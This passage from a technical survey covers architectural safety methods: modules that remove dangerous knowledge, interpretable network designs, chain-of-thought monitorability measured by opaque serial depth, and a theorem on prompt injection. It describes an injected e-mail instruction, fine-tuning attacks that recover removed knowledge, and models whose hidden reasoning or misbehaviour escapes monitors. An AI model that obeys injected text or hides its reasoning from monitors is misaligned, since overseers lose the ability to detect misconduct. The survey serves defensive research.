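$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i=2}^{N} m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

E₁ is the core, which is always on. Every other E is a module, and its switch m is 1 or 0. On virology text, the model predicts using the core and the virology module. Training always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). On a fifth of the batches of general text, the software also turns on a random module, so that the core learns to work with or without one. A single training run with four modules gives 16 combinations, or capability profiles, whereas filtering needs a new run for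 each.

The models in the main experiment had 800 million parameters and trained on 16 billion tokens of general text, plus about 40 million each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The researchers compared five profiles with five separately filtered models, using the same kind of compute ratio as in the table above. On average across the profiles, GRAM roughly matched the filtered models on general text, on the subjects it was meant to keep and on those it was meant to lose, with a fifth of the training compute. Exact figures are available for a smaller test on children's stories, where GRAM scored 0.94 on general stories and 0.95 on the topics it kept, while filtering scored 0.96 on both.

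Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a simpler method, did as well as GRAM in the main experiment. It adds a small set of weights for one subject to a filtered model and trains only those weights. GRAM did better in two situations. When the researchers turned on all four subjects at once, GRAM's virology score held steady, while LoRA became worse at everything. When half the training text had no labels, GRAM scored 0.60 on removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for both LoRA and filtering.

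In the scaling experiment, GRAM stayed close to the filtered model at every size, so its gap to an ordinary model on the removed subjects also widened as models grew. However, larger models were still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The result at 5 billion parameters is the least certain, because it comes from a single run in which GRAM did unexpectedly well on virology, the subject it was meant to keep. Roland and colleagues, who report these results, attribute the virology result to their training settings.

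Roland and colleagues' fine-tuning attack used only about half a million tokens per subject, compared with 305 million in *Deep Ignorance*. GRAM withstood it about as well as filtering did, while a post-training unlearning method mostly failed. They describe this as a test against a limited attacker and expect an attacker with more resources to recover part of the knowledge.

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning might weaken or strengthen the separation, but nobody has yet tested either on a GRAM model. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the company has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will.

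### Moving knowledge after pretraining

SGTM and GRAM both require a developer to pretrain a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma et al., October 2026) introduced REX, a method for models that already exist. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the models used in the paper, has 256 experts in each layer and uses eight for each token.

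1. For each expert, the software measures how much more often the router chooses it for hazardous text than for general text. It copies the eight experts with the largest difference in each layer and weakens the originals.
2. The model trains on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the copies, and general text updates only the original experts, with the copies switched off. Two extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous text to the copies and keep general text away from them.
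3. The developer removes the copies and uses RMU to clean up what remains.
4. The developer puts the copies back for ordinary post-training, then removes them again before releasing the model.

Gradient masking alone left most of the knowledge in the model. Intern-S2, another of the three models, initially answered 83.4 per cent of WMDP's biology questions correctly, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. With masking alone, it still scored 68.4 per cent after the developers removed the copies, keeping about three quarters of its score above chance. Masking controls where a model stores new knowledge, which is enough when training starts from scratch. In a finished model, the knowledge is already spread through the original experts, and masking does not erase it.

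Switching off the copies for general text and training the router lowered the score only a little more, to 64.3 per cent. The original experts then had to handle general text without the copies, and they lost some of their unused hazardous knowledge. But the attention blocks and other shared weights were frozen throughout, so they kept whatever knowledge they held. The table shows how each further step changed the three models' biology scores.

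| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Copies removed, no cleanup | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Cleanup only | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| Copies removed, then cleanup | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Cleanup only, after fine-tuning | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| Copies removed, then cleanup, after fine-tuning | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Full method, fine-tuned with the copies in place | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

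Before fine-tuning, most of the reduction came from the cleanup. The benefit of moving the knowledge appeared after fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, from which the researchers had excluded life-science material. This fine-tuning undid nearly all of the cleanup's effect in a model whose knowledge had not been moved. Scores rose much less with the full method, presumably because the copies absorbed much of what the model relearned before the developer removed them. On cybersecurity, models given the full method ended with scores between 27 and 34 per cent, compared with 51 to 59 per cent for the original models.

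The best results depend on fine-tuning with the hazardous experts attached, which only the developer can do. Someone who downloads the public model has to fine-tune it without them. The second-last row of the table is the closest test of this, and scores there returned to between 56 and 65 per cent even though the training data was harmless. REX therefore protects a model better during the developer's own post-training than after release.

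The method also removed legitimate knowledge. Before fine-tuning, MMLU scores fell by 4.0 to 5.6 points in the biology experiments, with most of the loss in biology and health. With the copies removed, Intern-S2 scored 68.2 per cent on these neighbouring subjects, compared with 85.8 per cent after the cleanup alone. On all other subjects, the two versions scored within a point of each other. Jin and colleagues also showed that the copies hold much of the target knowledge. Putting them back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 model raised its biology score from 32.4 to 80.8 per cent. Removing the same number of randomly chosen experts from Intern-S2 hardly affected its score.

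### Who holds the module

Anyone with the complete weights has the dangerous module and can leave it switched on, so access control works only while the developer keeps the complete version on its own servers and prevents theft. Filtering has an advantage here because, if the developer never trains an unfiltered version, no one can steal a more dangerous one.

A developer can delete the modules before publishing the weights. The published model would then have much the same weaknesses as a filtered one, and Shilov and colleagues expect their own method to be as vulnerable as filtering to facts supplied in a prompt. According to AE Studio's company newsletter, *GRAM momentum edition*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has named GRAM as one of the promising ways to make open-weight models safer.

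### Whether abilities divide by subject

All of these methods assume that a dangerous ability has its own parts of the network. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found some support for this in ordinary models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Switching off as few as five attention heads lowered performance on a skill such as mathematics or programming by up to 60 per cent, with little effect on unrelated tasks. But a model that kept the heads for one skill and lost most of its other heads performed poorly, so much of the necessary computation happens elsewhere. Some heads also served many skills. Removing a part that a skill depends on can disable the skill but leave most of what a model would need to relearn it.

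Planning an attack on a computer network, for instance, requires programming, knowledge of networks and general problem-solving, all of which a developer wants to keep. A module can hold the specialised facts, but these may be the easiest part for a user to supply. Roland and colleagues examined individual tokens and found that removing a module raised the loss mainly on a small number of subject-specific words. This is consistent with the module holding vocabulary and facts, though next-token loss is a weak measure of whether the model can still reason through a task. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing could in principle remove a narrower set of abilities than filtering, but they acknowledge that removing one ability may necessarily harm others that depend on it.

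The proxy domains may make separation look easier than it is. Spanish has its own vocabulary and Lisp has a distinctive syntax, so a network can quickly match a passage to its module. Instructions for misusing a pathogen, however, look much like ordinary microbiology. Biology also made up 3.7 per cent of the Wikipedia corpus, probably far more than the share of dangerous text on the web, so the set-aside weights had more text to learn from. REX is the only one of these methods whose developers tested it on questions about hazardous knowledge, and it also lost the most performance in neighbouring subjects.

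## Scaling studies of architectures built to be interpretable

A developer can delete a module without understanding how it works. Some researchers instead redesign the network so that people can understand what it computes, which might let them catch a fault before it does harm.

Ordinary networks are hard to interpret mainly because of superposition, the overlap between features, which Li, Chen and colleagues examined in their work on toxic text. If one neuron responds both to French text and to chemical formulas, an observer who sees a high value must check many other neurons to tell which is present.

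Researchers can try to separate a model's features after training, with tools such as the sparse autoencoder that Rathi and Radford used to find medical features. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary training does not ensure that the features found this way match what the model uses. A classifier may detect information that the network ignores, and autoencoders trained from different random starting points find different features. The paper argues for building interpretable parts into the model from the start.

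### Routes to a readable network

In their survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) count a design as intrinsically interpretable if the model computes its output using the readable parts, so that changing them changes the output. They describe five families of such designs. One restricts the network to functions that people can plot or write down. Another keeps different kinds of meaning in separate vectors, such as one for each sense of a word. The other three use named concepts, specialised modules and sparsity, respectively.

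A concept bottleneck makes the model score a list of named concepts and then predict from those scores. A strict bottleneck discards any information the list doesn't cover, which often lowers accuracy. Hybrid designs carry that information through a side channel, but predictions can then bypass the named concepts.

In mixture-of-experts models, which are one kind of modular design, an observer can see which experts the router chose for a token, but not what they computed. In the REX experiments, hazardous knowledge remained in the original experts, which showed that experts do not necessarily divide by subject. Sparse designs cut most of the connections between neurons, leaving only a few to trace for each neuron.

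### Steerling's concept module

The largest experiment in this section is Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters that Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It learns to fill in masked tokens and generates text in blocks of 64 tokens.

The concepts came from the training text. A language model tagged 44 million short passages, and software grouped the tags into about 33,600 topics, such as academic and commercial publishing. The team added about 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 related to alignment. A classifier with 0.6 billion parameters then labelled the whole corpus. This should have taken about 2 per cent as much compute as training.

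Before the final matrix turns the last layer's vector h into token scores, Steerling splits h into three parts:

$$h = \sum_i k_i K_i + \sum_j u_j U_j + \varepsilon$$

Kᵢ is a learned vector for named concept i, and kᵢ, between 0 and 1, is how active that concept is. The second sum does the same for 101,196 unnamed concepts that the model develops during training, and ε is whatever remains. If W_y is the row of the final matrix for token y, the token's score is

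$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\, K_i \cdot W_y + \sum_j u_j\, U_j \cdot W_y + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

Suppose the publishing concept has an activity of 0.8 and its vector's product with the row for "paperback" is 5. The concept then contributes 0.8 × 5 = 4 points to the score. If other named concepts add 1 point, unnamed concepts 2 and the remainder 0.5, the total is 7.5, and publishing accounts for just over half.

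Extra loss terms train the model to activate the labelled concepts, shrink the remainder and keep the named and unnamed parts independent. Early in training, the software often replaces the model's own estimates with the correct labels, which makes the model less likely to store unrelated information in a named concept. The finished model uses at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts for each token.

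Users can also trace an output to the prompt by estimating how the score changes when the real token replaces a masked one. Masked tokens are a fair way to represent missing information here because the model saw them throughout training. A third tool finds training passages similar to the output, but Madsen and colleagues do not claim that those passages caused it.

### Turning a concept up or down

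To amplify a concept, the software adds a multiple of its vector to the network's internal vectors from a chosen layer onward. To suppress a concept, it subtracts the vector and lowers the scores of tokens associated with the concept. It leaves other tokens alone because simple subtraction raises the scores of tokens that point the opposite way. For example, suppressing the concept of publishing by simple subtraction promoted the words "problem" and "breakpoints".

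The table shows average ratings from an AI judge for 72 random concepts. The judge rated the presence of the concept and the quality of the writing from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after midtraining | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

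The first three rows are for the model before midtraining. At that stage steering worked poorly for rarer concepts, and roughly a third never became active at any strength. Madsen and colleagues then used midtraining to have the model practice responding to steering. Steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but the writing was worse. All these scores are for amplification. Madsen and colleagues give no scores for suppression, which would matter more to a developer trying to prevent harmful output. They also did not test whether a hostile prompt can counteract steering, a test that Castillo and colleagues ran on their separate channel.

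### The cost in loss

Madsen and colleagues trained small next-token and diffusion models with and without the concept module. They fitted the losses with a standard scaling law:

$$L(P, D) = L_\infty + \frac{A}{P^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and L∞ is the loss that would remain however large P and D became. The other letters are constants estimated from the small models. For a diffusion model of Steerling's size with the module, the formula predicted a loss of 2.61 nats, and the actual loss was 2.72.

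A nat is the unit of loss when loss is calculated with natural logarithms. One extra nat means that the model gives the correct token a probability lower by a factor of about 2.7, so the gap of 0.11 nats means that Steerling's probabilities for correct tokens were typically about 10 per cent lower than predicted. A simpler formula without L∞ predicted a loss of 2.25, which was off by 0.47.

The gap of 0.11 nats is the forecast's error, not the module's effect on loss, because the small models used for the forecast also had the module. Measuring that effect at this size would require an otherwise identical 8-billion-parameter model without the module, which the team did not train.

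For the small models, they report the module's effect as a change in how fast the loss falls with compute C. The best loss for diffusion models fell in proportion to C^−0.053 without the module and C^−0.072 with it. For next-token models, the exponents were −0.060 and −0.070. Taken literally, these exponents mean that models with the module would reach a lower loss than ordinary ones, given enough compute. A more likely explanation for the faster fall, which Madsen and colleagues also give, is that the fixed list of concepts is a heavy burden on very small models. The module makes up about 89 per cent of the parameters in the smallest model and 4 per cent in Steerling.

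This supports their claim that the penalty does not grow with scale, but the evidence covers a narrower range than their phrase "three orders of magnitude" suggests. The small models with the module span a 31-fold range of compute, and those without it span a 17-fold range. Steerling used about 250 times as much compute as the largest of these small models.

On seven benchmarks, the base model averaged 51.6 per cent. Six open models of similar size, trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute, averaged 57.8. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when the model averaged 33.6 per cent and five such models averaged 45.4. These comparisons cannot isolate the module's effect on scores, because the models also differ in data and training. For example, Steerling's developers found that they had masked too much text late in pretraining, which lowered the model's scores on knowledge tests, and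 that the corpus contained too little mathematics and code.

### Measuring readability

Four measures track whether the module works as intended. Concept loss is the error in detecting labelled concepts. Independence loss measures the overlap between the named and unnamed parts. Concept contribution is the share of a token's score that comes from named and unnamed concepts together, calculated from absolute values. Concept alignment is an AI judge's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens a concept promotes match its name.

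All four improved with compute in the small models. The table compares Steerling after midtraining with two forecasts, one based on compute alone and the other on parameters and tokens separately.

| Measure | Better if | Forecast from compute | Forecast from parameters and tokens | Steerling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | Lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | Lower | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
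| Concept contribution | Higher | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Concept alignment | Higher | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Madsen and colleagues emphasise that independence was better than the first forecast, but it was much worse than the second, which fitted the small models more closely. Independence also worsened during instruction tuning, to 2.86. A design that separates concepts in pretraining may therefore need further work to keep them separate.

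Even a poor model could achieve a low concept loss, as this one did, because the loss averages over more than 33,000 labels, nearly all of them absent from any given passage. In one test, the labelling classifier assigned about eight labels to each passage. If that is typical, a model that gave every label the same tiny probability would have a loss of about 0.0023.

### What the named concepts leave out

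The three parts of h always add up to h, even if the concepts are meaningless, because the software defines ε as whatever the concepts don't cover. A concept contribution of 0.876 doesn't show that the named concepts contribute much, because the score also includes the unnamed concepts and could be close to 1 even if the named ones contributed very little.

In a test with 1.5-billion-parameter models, the team removed ε and forced every prediction through the concepts. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, fell from about 36 to 31 per cent, so they kept ε in Steerling. Random guessing would score 25 per cent. Even the stricter version could send information through the unnamed concepts.

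Named concepts can also encode more information than their names suggest. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Its label would mislead a reader even though its contribution to the score would be correct. The independence loss does not prevent this, and it detects only linear relationships between the named and unnamed parts.

The labels on the list mostly describe what a passage is about. A topic such as computer security is little help in telling whether the model is assisting a defender or an attacker. Behaviour that is rare in the corpus is also unlikely to get a label. In a study of 100 concepts, participants saw only the words most strongly associated with each one. They found a recognisable idea in 55 per cent of responses and no clear one in 17 per cent. When people rated names for 34 of the concepts, they preferred the automatic names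 to those written by other people, so the naming seems sound.

The module also comes after the network's 32 ordinary layers. It can show that a prediction drew on a certain concept, but not the reasoning that led the network to that concept. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and do not claim that the whole model is understandable.

### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers make much more of the computation readable but require far more compute. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, leaving about one weight in a thousand in the sparsest models.

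The researchers then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks. A circuit consists of nodes, such as neurons, and the nonzero weights that connect them. To test a circuit, they froze every other node at its average value. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

One circuit, with 12 nodes and 9 connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it:

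1. In the first layer, one neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
3. The copied signal raises the score of the matching mark.

Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues realised that a long list would dilute the average, and the full model did make mistakes on long nested lists. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes.

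Each of the three circuits they studied by hand took about a day of a researcher's work. Circuits for harder tasks were less tidy, with some concepts still spread over several nodes. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as ordinary models of the same ability. Making the network wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the models more capable and easier to interpret, but the researchers could not keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

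A use that needs less compute would be to explain an existing model. In early experiments, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with small mappings that convert between their internal vectors. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark also changed the ordinary model's prediction. The researchers suggest doing this for a narrow subject such as deception, but have so far tried it only on details of Python.

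### Whether readable models are safer

Neither Steerling's developers nor the OpenAI team tested whether their designs reduce harmful behaviour. They report no attack success rates and no trials in which people search for a hidden fault. The bracket experiment comes closest to such a test, because the researchers used their understanding of the circuit to predict a failure, though a harmless one.

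Partial readability could create a false sense of security, which Barez and colleagues list among the risks of interpretability research. An inspector might see only harmless topics among Steerling's named concepts while important information passes through the unnamed ones. Madsen and colleagues suggest that future training could reward models for the concepts they use, but this might teach a model to move the same information into the unnamed concepts. Readable reasoning text could have the same problem.

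Steering has the same weakness here as in the 4chan experiment. Guide Labs released Steerling's weights with the tools for steering, so users can steer towards harm or not steer at all.

In a direct test, researchers would train the same hidden fault into two models that differ only in the concept module. Inspectors who did not know the fault would then try to find and correct it. The researchers would compare how well the inspectors did on each model and how much the corrections damaged its other abilities.

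## Formal analyses of hidden reasoning and of mixed instructions and data

Concept-based models such as Steerling make part of a network's internal activity readable. Many other models already write out readable intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering hard questions, because doing so improves their answers. A person or another model can check those steps for signs of misconduct. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, recommends such monitoring alongside other safety methods but warns that it may be fragile.

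This monitoring is useful partly because of the network's design. In an ordinary transformer, each layer takes its input from the layer below, at the same position in the text or an earlier one. The last layer's output can return to the first layer only as a token the model has written, so a long chain of dependent steps has to pass through the text at some point.

### Serial depth

The serial depth of a calculation is the number of rounds it takes when any number of people can work on it at once. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a serial depth of three, because four people can add the numbers in pairs, two can add those results in pairs, and one can add the last two. Squaring a number eight times in a row has a serial depth of eight, because each squaring needs the previous result.

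Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this into a measure for neural networks. They picture a calculation as a circuit of gates, each of which performs one simple operation on at most two numbers. The depth of a network with weights θ is

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C} \; \max_{P \text{ in } C} \; \mathrm{length}(P)$$

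where f is the function the network computes, C is any circuit that computes the same function, and P is any path through that circuit from input to output. The circuit may not be vastly larger than the network. Without this limit, a gigantic table listing the output for every possible input would count as a shallow circuit.

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of sequential computation steps between two points that people can read. Suppose a model has 60 layers and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The whole calculation can run through 60,000 layer steps in a row, but never more than 60 without a readable token. If the designers instead loop the 60 layers 100 times between tokens, feeding the last layer's vectors back into the first, the model can take 6,000 layer steps without a readable token.

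Depth matters because, under widely believed conjectures, a shallow circuit of reasonable size cannot solve some problems that a computer can solve in a reasonable time. These problems include some kinds of planning, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues infer that a shallow network would struggle to do much planning between one token and the next.

### Computing an upper bound

Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably infeasible, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate an upper bound on its depth. The network's own operations already form a circuit, except that many of them combine more than two numbers. The method replaces each of these with a tree of two-number operations, so that adding n numbers takes log₂ n rounds, rounded up. The length of the longest path through the resulting circuit is the upper bound.

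Their smallest example has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

1. The first layer multiplies the input by its weights and applies a nonlinear function, which takes 2 rounds.
2. The second layer multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds and applies the nonlinear function, which takes 4.
3. The output multiplies and adds four numbers, which takes 3, for a total of 9.

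For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the bound is 11,322 + 20 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length adds 20, and the bound at the model's maximum length is 11,662. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released software that calculates a bound in seconds, though its results are about 28 per cent higher than those they worked out by hand.

The table shows how the bound grows in different designs. L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, D the length of each token's vector, and H the number of hidden reasoning steps.

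| Design | What the network passes on unread | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Nothing that returns to an earlier layer | L (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent layers | A hidden state, from each token to the next | (L + T) log D |
| Hidden reasoning | The last layer's vector, back to the first layer | L × H (log T + log D) |
| Memory of stored vectors, kept between conversations | Results of earlier hidden work | No limit |

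A low bound rules out long hidden chains of steps, but a high one may only mean that nobody has found a shallower circuit. Neither bound shows whether a model uses the depth it has, or whether the text it writes gives its real reasons. The measure also ignores width, and a shallow network can do a great deal of computation in parallel. Most importantly, someone has to decide what counts as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no formal definition captures this.

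### The efficiency case

Hidden reasoning, also called latent reasoning, is attractive because writing out a chain of thought is slow. Each token takes a full pass through the network, and a chain can run to thousands of tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 150,000 also carries only about 17 bits of information, while a vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers holds 65,536 bits. A model that passes on the vector instead of a token does not have to settle on one word.

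In practice, hidden reasoning loses some accuracy compared with written reasoning. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, compared models with a billion parameters on school mathematics. The model that wrote out its steps solved 61.9 per cent of the problems, and one with no reasoning solved 25.5 per cent. Two models that reasoned in a few hidden vectors solved 55.5 and 56.1 per cent, more than four fifths of the gain from written reasoning. On common-sense questions, the model with no reasoning did best.

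Text diffusion saves time in another way, by producing many tokens at once. DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in 2026, usually needs 12 to 16 passes to write a block of 256 tokens, while an ordinary model needs 256.

### DiffusionGemma

DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block in each pass. Between passes it hands on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends all the candidates for that position:

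$$s = \sum_v p_v\, e_v$$

Here p is the probability the model gives to token v, and e is the vector for that token. If the model gives "cat" a probability of 70 per cent and "dog" 30 per cent, the blend contains both vectors, although the visible token is only one of the two words.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) calculates a bound on the model's opaque serial depth under two alternative assumptions. If nobody can read the blended vectors, the bound is 608,016, which is 28.6 times that of Gemma 4 26B, the ordinary model with the same base design. This figure assumes the maximum of 48 passes, and it would be about a third as high at the usual number. If people can read the vectors, the bound is 23,571, only 1.1 times that of Gemma 4 26B.

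To test which assumption is closer to the truth, the researchers kept only the eight most likely tokens in each blend, or only those with a probability above 3 per cent. Scores on coding, mathematics and science tests did not fall. They then examined these tokens in answers to 800 user prompts. With the 3 per cent limit, most were guesses at the final text, matching or resembling the final token in the same position or a neighbouring one. The top-eight lists contained many unreadable tokens, because late in the process one token often has nearly all the probability and the other seven are arbitrary.

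This is good evidence that DiffusionGemma does little hidden reasoning between passes. But the retained tokens also kept their exact probabilities, so each step passes on a weighted list of tokens, which holds more information than plain text would. Later words can also influence earlier ones, so the order of the reasoning is hard to reconstruct even when each snapshot is readable. In tests of how much a monitor could learn from the model's output, DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4. Engels and colleagues warn that the result depends on this model's design, which keeps the blends close to the vectors of real tokens. Different training, or a lot of reinforcement learning, could make a similar model much harder to read.

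Their figures also show how rough these bounds are. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had suggested that mixture-of-experts models are shallower than ordinary ones, based on one example with 28 layers. Using the same software, Engels and colleagues obtained a bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B, an ordinary model.

### A stricter definition

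In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (September 2026), Sheffield, Westover and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research first proposed a rule for deciding which model outputs count as readable. An output qualifies if the model first learned to produce it by imitating material people understand, it uses only tokens that got their meaning that way, and nobody has since changed the model to treat those tokens as another kind of data. Developers can apply the rule before training begins, using only the model's design and training plan.

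For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of length d and a text of S tokens, they estimate

$$\text{depth} \approx L \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

A model with 60 layers, vectors of length 4,096 and 131,072 tokens has a depth of 4,920, or 82 per layer. Looping the layers 100 times raises the depth to 492,000. By this measure, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Even one extra loop would double the depth, which would equal years of ordinary growth.

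DiffusionGemma counts as deep under this rule because its blended vectors are not tokens from the original vocabulary. Sheffield and colleagues know of the evidence that people can often interpret these vectors, but doubt that interpretation methods will keep working as models grow. The two groups' depth figures for the model differ by a factor of about 26. The stricter rule is safer for planning because it doesn't rely on an interpretability result that may not hold for the next model. But it has gaps, since the depth stays the same even if reinforcement learning turns a model's written reasoning into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues also consider the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, a flaw in their definition, because it comes from long sequences of trivial operations.

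The measure has already entered public debate. OpenAI's chief scientist said in 2026 that the depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues point out that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it. According to the OpenAI system card quoted in the essay *astra is hard to monitor*, Astra's written reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs. Greater depth may be one cause, but the public evidence does not show whether it is.

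### Written and hidden reasoning compared

Ferreira and colleagues tested directly whether hidden reasoning is harder to monitor. They added a hint to each question, such as a user's remark about what the answer might be, and asked monitors to detect when the hint had changed the model's answer. They scored the monitors on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The best monitor in most cases was a small classifier trained on the network's internal activity at the answer. On mathematics it scored about 0.9 whether the model had reasoned in text or in hidden vectors. Monitors that read the text also did well on mathematics, because when a hint had changed the answer, the answer disagreed with the last written calculation 79 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent otherwise. On common-sense questions, the model could write plausible support for either answer, so the text was much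 less useful. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the task and the monitor's access to the network matter more than whether the reasoning is hidden.

The classifiers scored lower when the researchers applied them to a new set of common-sense questions. The score fell by 0.05, to 0.76, for the model with written reasoning. For the two hidden-reasoning models it fell by 0.17 and 0.25, in one case to 0.53, which is barely better than chance. The classifiers also need access to the weights and labelled examples of the behaviour, and a developer will not have examples of misconduct nobody has thought of. All the models had only a billion parameters, and the researchers had trained them to rely on hints.

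Evidence on looped networks is mixed too. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) reports tests of a 1.4-billion-parameter model with four loops and with eight. In one stress test, a score for whether the written reasoning stated and used the deciding factor fell from 77.9 to 41.8 per cent on logic and from 40.8 to 23.6 per cent on science. Other tasks showed weaker or different trends. As a group, looped models were not substantially harder to monitor than ordinary models of the same size or depth.

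A fixed design does not guarantee readable reasoning either. Sheffield and colleagues describe research that aims to train a model to carry out several steps of its written reasoning in a single pass, which shortens the text without increasing the depth. Depth limits the number of consecutive hidden steps, but a better-trained model may get more done within that limit, for instance by recalling a result that a weaker model has to derive. The 2026 paper *Monitoring Monitorability* found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor. A developer who rules out loops and hidden vectors therefore removes one threat to monitoring, but still has to measure how much reasoning each new model does without writing it down.

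### Orders and material in one channel

A separate design problem is that a model's input can mix instructions with data. An e-mail assistant receives its user's request and the text of the e-mails as one sequence of tokens. If an e-mail contains the sentence "forward the last invoice to this address", the assistant may follow it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The word "forward" enters the network as the same vector whether it comes from the user or from a stranger. Developers usually mark the boundary between instructions and data with special tokens or a written explanation, which the model has to learn to use.

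Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that no amount of training can make this completely safe. They define a property called semantic-faithful control. Let s be the trusted instructions, and let u and u′ be two untrusted texts with the same meaning, such as a request in plain English and the same request in a coded form. The property holds if

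$$u \equiv u' \;\Rightarrow\; \Pi\,Y(s \,\|\, u) = \Pi\,Y(s \,\|\, u')$$

for all such texts. Y stands for the probabilities of the model's possible actions, and Π keeps only control decisions, such as whether to refuse, use a tool or write to memory. These decisions may depend on what a text means but not on how someone has encoded it.

The theorem covers networks that process trusted and untrusted text together, have no unforgeable record of where each token came from, and make their control decisions from the shared result. It also assumes that the internal vectors for the two kinds of text overlap, and that there are endless ways to encode the same meaning. The argument has three steps:

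1. A detector that sees only the internal vectors cannot always tell trusted text from untrusted. With equal amounts of each, its lowest possible error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV measures how far apart the two distributions are, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. At 0.8, the detector is wrong 10 per cent of the time.
2. Attention carries information from untrusted text into the positions where the model makes its decisions. A model that blocked this completely could not use the text at all.
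3. The network must therefore rely on what it learned from examples. Training covers a finite number of encodings, so correct behaviour on those does not guarantee correct behaviour on the rest.

The argument depends mostly on its last step, which proves less than the word "impossible" suggests. It shows that training examples cannot certify a network, which is true of almost any learned behaviour, but not that every such network has a flaw. For example, a model that refuses every request satisfies the property perfectly, though it is useless. Satisfying the property also does not make a model resistant to injection. A model that obeyed every order it found in an e-mail, however the sender had encoded it, would satisfy the definition but be completely insecure.

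The measurements accompanying the proof are modest. In three vocabularies, 62 to 82 per cent of the tokens in a collection of system instructions also appeared in ordinary user messages. Pant and colleagues tried five known injection techniques on two models. Both models refused every time, although the injected text changed the length and wording of their replies.

The theorem leaves several designs open, so it is most useful as a guide to what might work. A network could process trusted and untrusted text in separate parts with a narrow connection between them. It could block attention from certain decisions to untrusted text, or attach to every token a tag that no text can alter. Software outside the model could also decide which actions to allow.

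### ASIDE

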